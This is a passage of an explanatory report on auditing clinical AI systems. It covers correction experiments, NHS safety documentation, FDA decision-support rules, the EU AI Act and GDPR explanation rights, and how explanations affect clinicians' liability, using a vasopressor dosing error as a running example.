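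The three sources are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran only on the Chinese cases. Longer cases also give a system more chances to go wrong. If each decision had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, 67% of cases with five decisions would include at least one unsafe decision. The figures describe potential harm, since nobody carried out the advice. They also can't establish whether the systems were less safe than ordinary care without the same ratings for doctors treating the same patients. Even so, they show that an audit of final diagnoses alone would miss most of the potential harm along the way.

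Chen and colleagues also tested how AI systems respond to correction. In 150 cases, they returned to the point where a system had made its first serious error and tried different kinds of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they stated the problem, the right action and the medical reason.

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next decision | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions |
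|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The detailed correction worked much better on the original error, and it worked about equally well as a structured form or as ordinary prose. But only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible next decision and no new unsafe problem.

The increase in new problems could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percentage points, so it is less certain than the improvement. Few of the corrections were themselves risky. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. If so, a doctor who corrects a system should be especially careful with its next recommendation for that patient, and an audit should follow corrected cases for several more decisions.

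### Returning findings to the model, the screen and the staff

An audit helps patients only if someone acts on its findings. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the threshold for an alert, or narrow the instructions for use. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can require a second person's approval, stop using the software for certain patients, or withdraw it. Lundström and Lindvall add that the remedy may be to change how people use the software, redesign the screen, or train staff.

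If an audit confirms that the dosing adviser does badly on patients with leaking valves, the hospital can warn doctors until the developer retrains it. The hospital could also exclude these patients, if it can identify them before the adviser runs. Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions could leave some groups with worse care, so the hospital should check what treatment the excluded patients get instead.

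Each repair needs its own follow-up. The auditors should rerun the cases that failed and a sample of cases the AI previously handled correctly, because retraining can improve results for one group and worsen them for another. They should also repeat the team measures, because the old explanations may no longer help. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

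Programmes for monitoring clinical AI are recent even at experienced institutions. *State of the AI* (2026) describes a radiology team that was formed in 2019 to develop and deploy its own algorithms but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Each algorithm now has a monitoring plan with performance targets and a hazard analysis.

### Explanations in NHS safety documents

Auditors could record their findings in the safety documents that the English NHS already requires for health software. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the software. Both require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what controls are in place. But the standards were written for conventional software and do not define what evidence an AI system's explanations should provide.

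Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding that evidence to the existing documents at five points:

| Stage | Document | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Hazard log | Which inputs matter most overall, and signs of bias |
| Checking the design | Risk management file | Whether explanations of single cases fit medical expectations |
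| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Release | Clinical safety case | A summary that links the findings to the remaining risks |
| Monitoring in use | Surveillance plan and reports | Whether the explanations change over time |

The proposal is practical in that safety officers would not have to create any new documents. Its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so it shows how to fill in the paperwork but not whether doing so prevents harm. A chart of sensible-looking inputs could also reassure a safety officer who should be testing the model, since explanations of a sound model and a useless one can look alike.

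The monitoring stage may be the most useful for an audit. If the hospital had tracked the dosing adviser's average SHAP score for lactate, the score would probably have jumped when the new analyser arrived. A week of sicker patients could have caused the same jump, so the hospital would still have had to compare the adviser's inputs with the chart. That check could have revealed the wrong unit before the patient with the leaking valve received the extra drug.

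## What law and liability require at each time

The NHS safety documents mainly serve the people who approve and monitor software. Other laws concern the doctor choosing a dose, or the investigator or patient who later wants to know what happened. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as medical devices, and a separate rule covers software inside health records. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", such as hospitals, which use them. It applies alongside medical device law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

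The table sorts the main duties by the time they serve, with their status in early December 2026.

| Time | Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | US exemption from device regulation | The clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | In force |
| **Decision** | US certification rule for health records | Users can see how predictive software was built and tested | Proposed for removal in December 2025 |
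| **Decision** | AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital can interpret the output | Medical devices: from 2 August 2028 |
| **Decision** | AI Act, Article 14 | A person can understand and override the system | Medical devices: from 2 August 2028 |
| **Afterwards** | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | The system logs events, and the provider and hospital keep the logs | Medical devices: from 2 August 2028 |
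| **Afterwards** | AI Act, Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | Since 2 August 2026, but very narrow for medical devices |
| **Afterwards** | AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person can get an explanation | Since 2 August 2026, but not for most clinical advice |
| **Afterwards** | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person can learn the logic of a fully automated decision | In force |
| **Afterwards** | US and EU device reporting rules | Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries | In force |

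### The American test for exemption

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the latest version, which the FDA issued on January 29 to replace one only three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

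1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

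Under the fourth condition, software must provide some form of run-time explanation to avoid device regulation. The FDA recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The FDA expects this even of complex or proprietary software, and wants the most useful information shown first to avoid overloading clinicians.

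Most of that is a global explanation, and the list doesn't include a SHAP chart. In the vasopressor case, the most useful item would have been the warning about unexpected values. If the screen had flagged a lactate of 18, the doctor might have checked the patient's chart and found 2.0.

But the vasopressor adviser would almost certainly fail the test. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent, and notes that urgency increases automation bias. An adviser that analysed a continuous blood pressure signal would also fail the first condition. In one FDA example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can escape enforcement, but the same tool is a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

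The FDA previously placed the rule on urgency under the third condition, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it to the fourth did not change the agency's overall approach. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical", a term that could cover many kinds of care, according to the National Law Review.

Software that recommends treatments previously had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives no reason to prefer the old rule, since physicians who saw a list of options did no better than those who saw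 one recommendation.

The test's bigger weakness is that it concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. Nobody has to show that clinicians reject more bad recommendations when they review the basis for them. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but clinicians can find software easy to use and still prescribe the wrong dose.

Passing the test also removes a safeguard that would apply after an incident. A manufacturer has to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. Exempt software is not a device, so its maker has no such duty, and the FDA may never learn of harm that the clinician's review failed to prevent.

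### Disclosure in American health records

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required makers of certified health record systems to show users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, its inputs, its training data and how its developers tested it for accuracy and fairness.

The requirement was still in force in December 2025, when the federal office responsible for it proposed removing it as part of a wider plan to cut certification rules. So a hospital buying software can't count on getting this information by law. It can ask for the same items in its contract, although a small hospital may have little power to insist.

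### Transparency and oversight under the AI Act

The European rules for the time of decision apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output, taking account of the available interpretation tools. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

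Neither article prescribes an explanation for every recommendation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that the Act requires suitable documentation and information, not explanation tools. A provider could probably comply with clear instructions and a well-designed screen, without SHAP charts or a similar tool. That flexibility seems sensible, since charts of that kind have done little to improve prescribing.

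The part on automation bias is weaker. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, but researchers have had little success training people about it.

### The postponement and who escapes it

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

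Software already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A company that first sold its dosing adviser in July 2028 could keep selling the same design to new hospitals in 2029 without meeting the requirements, but a competitor that launched in September 2028 could not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and that may include systems in public hospitals.

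This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose an investigation recommends adding valve disease to the adviser's inputs. If regulators consider that a significant design change, the developer will have to bring the whole system into compliance. The developer may prefer to issue a warning and leave the model unchanged.

The requirements may also shrink before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the overlapping duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. In a separate proposal to revise device law, it wanted to move medical devices into a part of the Act where very few articles apply directly. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposed the move. The Digital Omnibus moved only machinery into that part.

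### Logs and incident reports

An investigator will depend most on the Act's logging rules. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and providers and hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for an investigation that starts promptly, but a patient may not sue until years later. The rules also do not specifically mention the explanation shown on the doctor's screen, so a hospital that wants to preserve it should require this in its own policy.

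Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These include an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission interpreted "indirectly" broadly in draft guidance from 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example of a sufficient indirect link.

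This definition hardly matters for most clinical AI, though, because under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the adviser systematically gave worse treatment to one ethnic group, its provider might have to report that under the AI Act. The fluid in one patient's lungs would fall under device law instead. European device law also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, including some near misses, so this is not necessarily a loss.

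Where Article 73 does apply, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the later evaluation of causes until they have informed the authorities (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The draft guidance also gives hospitals 24 hours to inform the provider. A hospital that found a unit error should therefore stop using the adviser and report the incident before correcting the data feed.

### The right to an explanation

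A patient may also want an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and Articles 13 to 15 entitle that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

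Most clinical advice falls outside these rules because a doctor makes the decision, but the rules could apply if she does little of the deciding herself. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A hospital whose doctors sign every recommended dose within seconds could face a similar argument.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person uses the output of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone whom the decision significantly affects, and who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. There are several limits:

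- It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. These include emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not advice on drug doses.
- It applies only where EU law does not already give the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The hospital has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less than explaining the model.

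A hospital could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by telling a patient that the software had assigned them a low priority and that a nurse had agreed after checking their pulse and breathing. That would help the patient challenge the decision, but an investigator would learn almost nothing about why the software made its suggestion.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

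The patient with the leaking valve therefore probably has no specific right to an explanation of the vasopressor dose. The GDPR's ordinary right of access may be more useful, because it entitles patients to a copy of their personal data, which could include the adviser's log showing the lactate of 18.

### Whether an explanation shifts the blame

If the patient sues for negligence, the court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have, given what she knew or ought to have known, though the details differ between countries. An explanation adds to what she ought to have known, so its effect on the claim depends on what it contained.

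The screen showed only "high lactate", which gave her a false reason to trust the dose. This might help her position, because the hospital's review might find that many competent doctors would have believed the explanation. Her position would be worse if the screen had displayed a warning that the adviser did not account for valve disease, because she would have ignored a specific warning. Either way, she would still have been expected to look at the monitor, which showed a blood pressure already above target.

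Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the usual arrangement is unfair to clinicians. The software makes a recommendation, and the clinician checks it and answers for the result. The clinician may be held liable without understanding how the software reached its recommendation or having much practical control over it. They add that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient is harmed and make them less able to take account of what each patient wants, which is what clinicians do best.

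Their argument is strong for the unit error, because the doctor did not choose the analyser, could not see the data feed and could not tell from the screen that anything was wrong with the lactate. It is weaker for the blood pressure, which she could see and knew how to interpret.

Explanations could make the problem worse, because once a screen lists reasons, a hospital or developer can say that the doctor had the chance to review them. The American exemption encourages this defence, since software qualifies on the basis that the doctor does not rely primarily on its recommendation. But doctors in the Imperial simulation failed to stop some extreme doses even when shown explanations. A court that treated an explanation as an effective safety check would hold doctors to a standard that the evidence does not support.

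### Explanations as a defence

A contrary view is that explanations protect clinicians. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) argue that doctors need explanations they can act on, for example to contest the software's output or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. A doctor who overrode the software could cite the reasons it displayed and explain why they did not fit her patient, while one who followed it could show that those reasons were medically sensible at the time.

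Mansi and colleagues note that fear of malpractice claims already affects care. Doctors order more tests and refer more patients to specialists, which raises costs, apparently without improving quality. They therefore suggest giving doctors two kinds of legal information. One is the law itself, such as who is liable for harm from software the hospital built itself. The other is ordinary material that someone could later use in court, such as the doctor's notes. A doctor who knows that her reason for overriding the AI may become evidence has cause to record it carefully, but she may also write it for a court instead of for the next doctor.

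In their review, Blackman and Veerapen reject the claim that a doctor cannot exercise due diligence, or take responsibility for a decision, if she uses software that nobody can explain. They compare such software to clinical practice guidelines, which doctors follow without examining all the evidence behind them, and nobody calls that irresponsible. They also argue that many arguments for explainability confuse using an unexplained system with letting it decide, or with ignoring every other source of information.

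Comparing an AI adviser to a clinical guideline works well for the general question of whether to use the adviser, because a doctor can know who produced either one and how well it performed. But a guideline is a fixed public text, so an expert witness can read it years later and say whether it supported the doctor's choice of dose. An expert can check a single output of the adviser this way only if the hospital kept the inputs and the developer kept the model. Without them, a doctor who relied on unexplained software may be unable to prove that she acted responsibly, even if she did.

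### Two meanings of accountability

Part of the disagreement comes from using "accountability" to mean both giving an explanation and being held responsible, which can involve blame, compensation or punishment. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. Usually, more people owe an explanation than end up responsible. For example, the engineer who installed the blood analyser might have to give evidence in court even if only the hospital has to pay.

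They also distinguish three kinds of account, which look like this in the vasopressor case:

| Kind of account | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The adviser recommended 0.40, and lactate had the highest SHAP score. |
| Causal explanation | With the correct lactate, the adviser would have recommended 0.20. |
| Justification | Raising the dose was right for this patient because... |

Explanation methods can provide the first and approximate the second. They can't provide the justification, as McDermid and colleagues also stress. Porter and colleagues warn that people may use technical data to avoid being asked for a justification. A developer could hand over thousands of SHAP scores without saying why it considered the model fit for patients with valve disease.

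However, responsibility does not always depend on a justification. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even without being at fault. Porter and colleagues give the example of an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing, and note that one purpose of such rules is to ensure that victims are compensated. A hospital may therefore have to compensate the patient for its doctor's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

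A new EU product liability directive could take some of the pressure off clinicians. It explicitly treats software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. For products that go on sale after that date, an injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Mansi and colleagues describe how hard it can be for lawyers to get and understand proprietary information about an algorithm. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

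The patient would still have to sue the right defendant. The model worked as designed when it received a lactate of 18. If the hospital had built the data feed, the developer could argue that the unit error was not a defect in its product.
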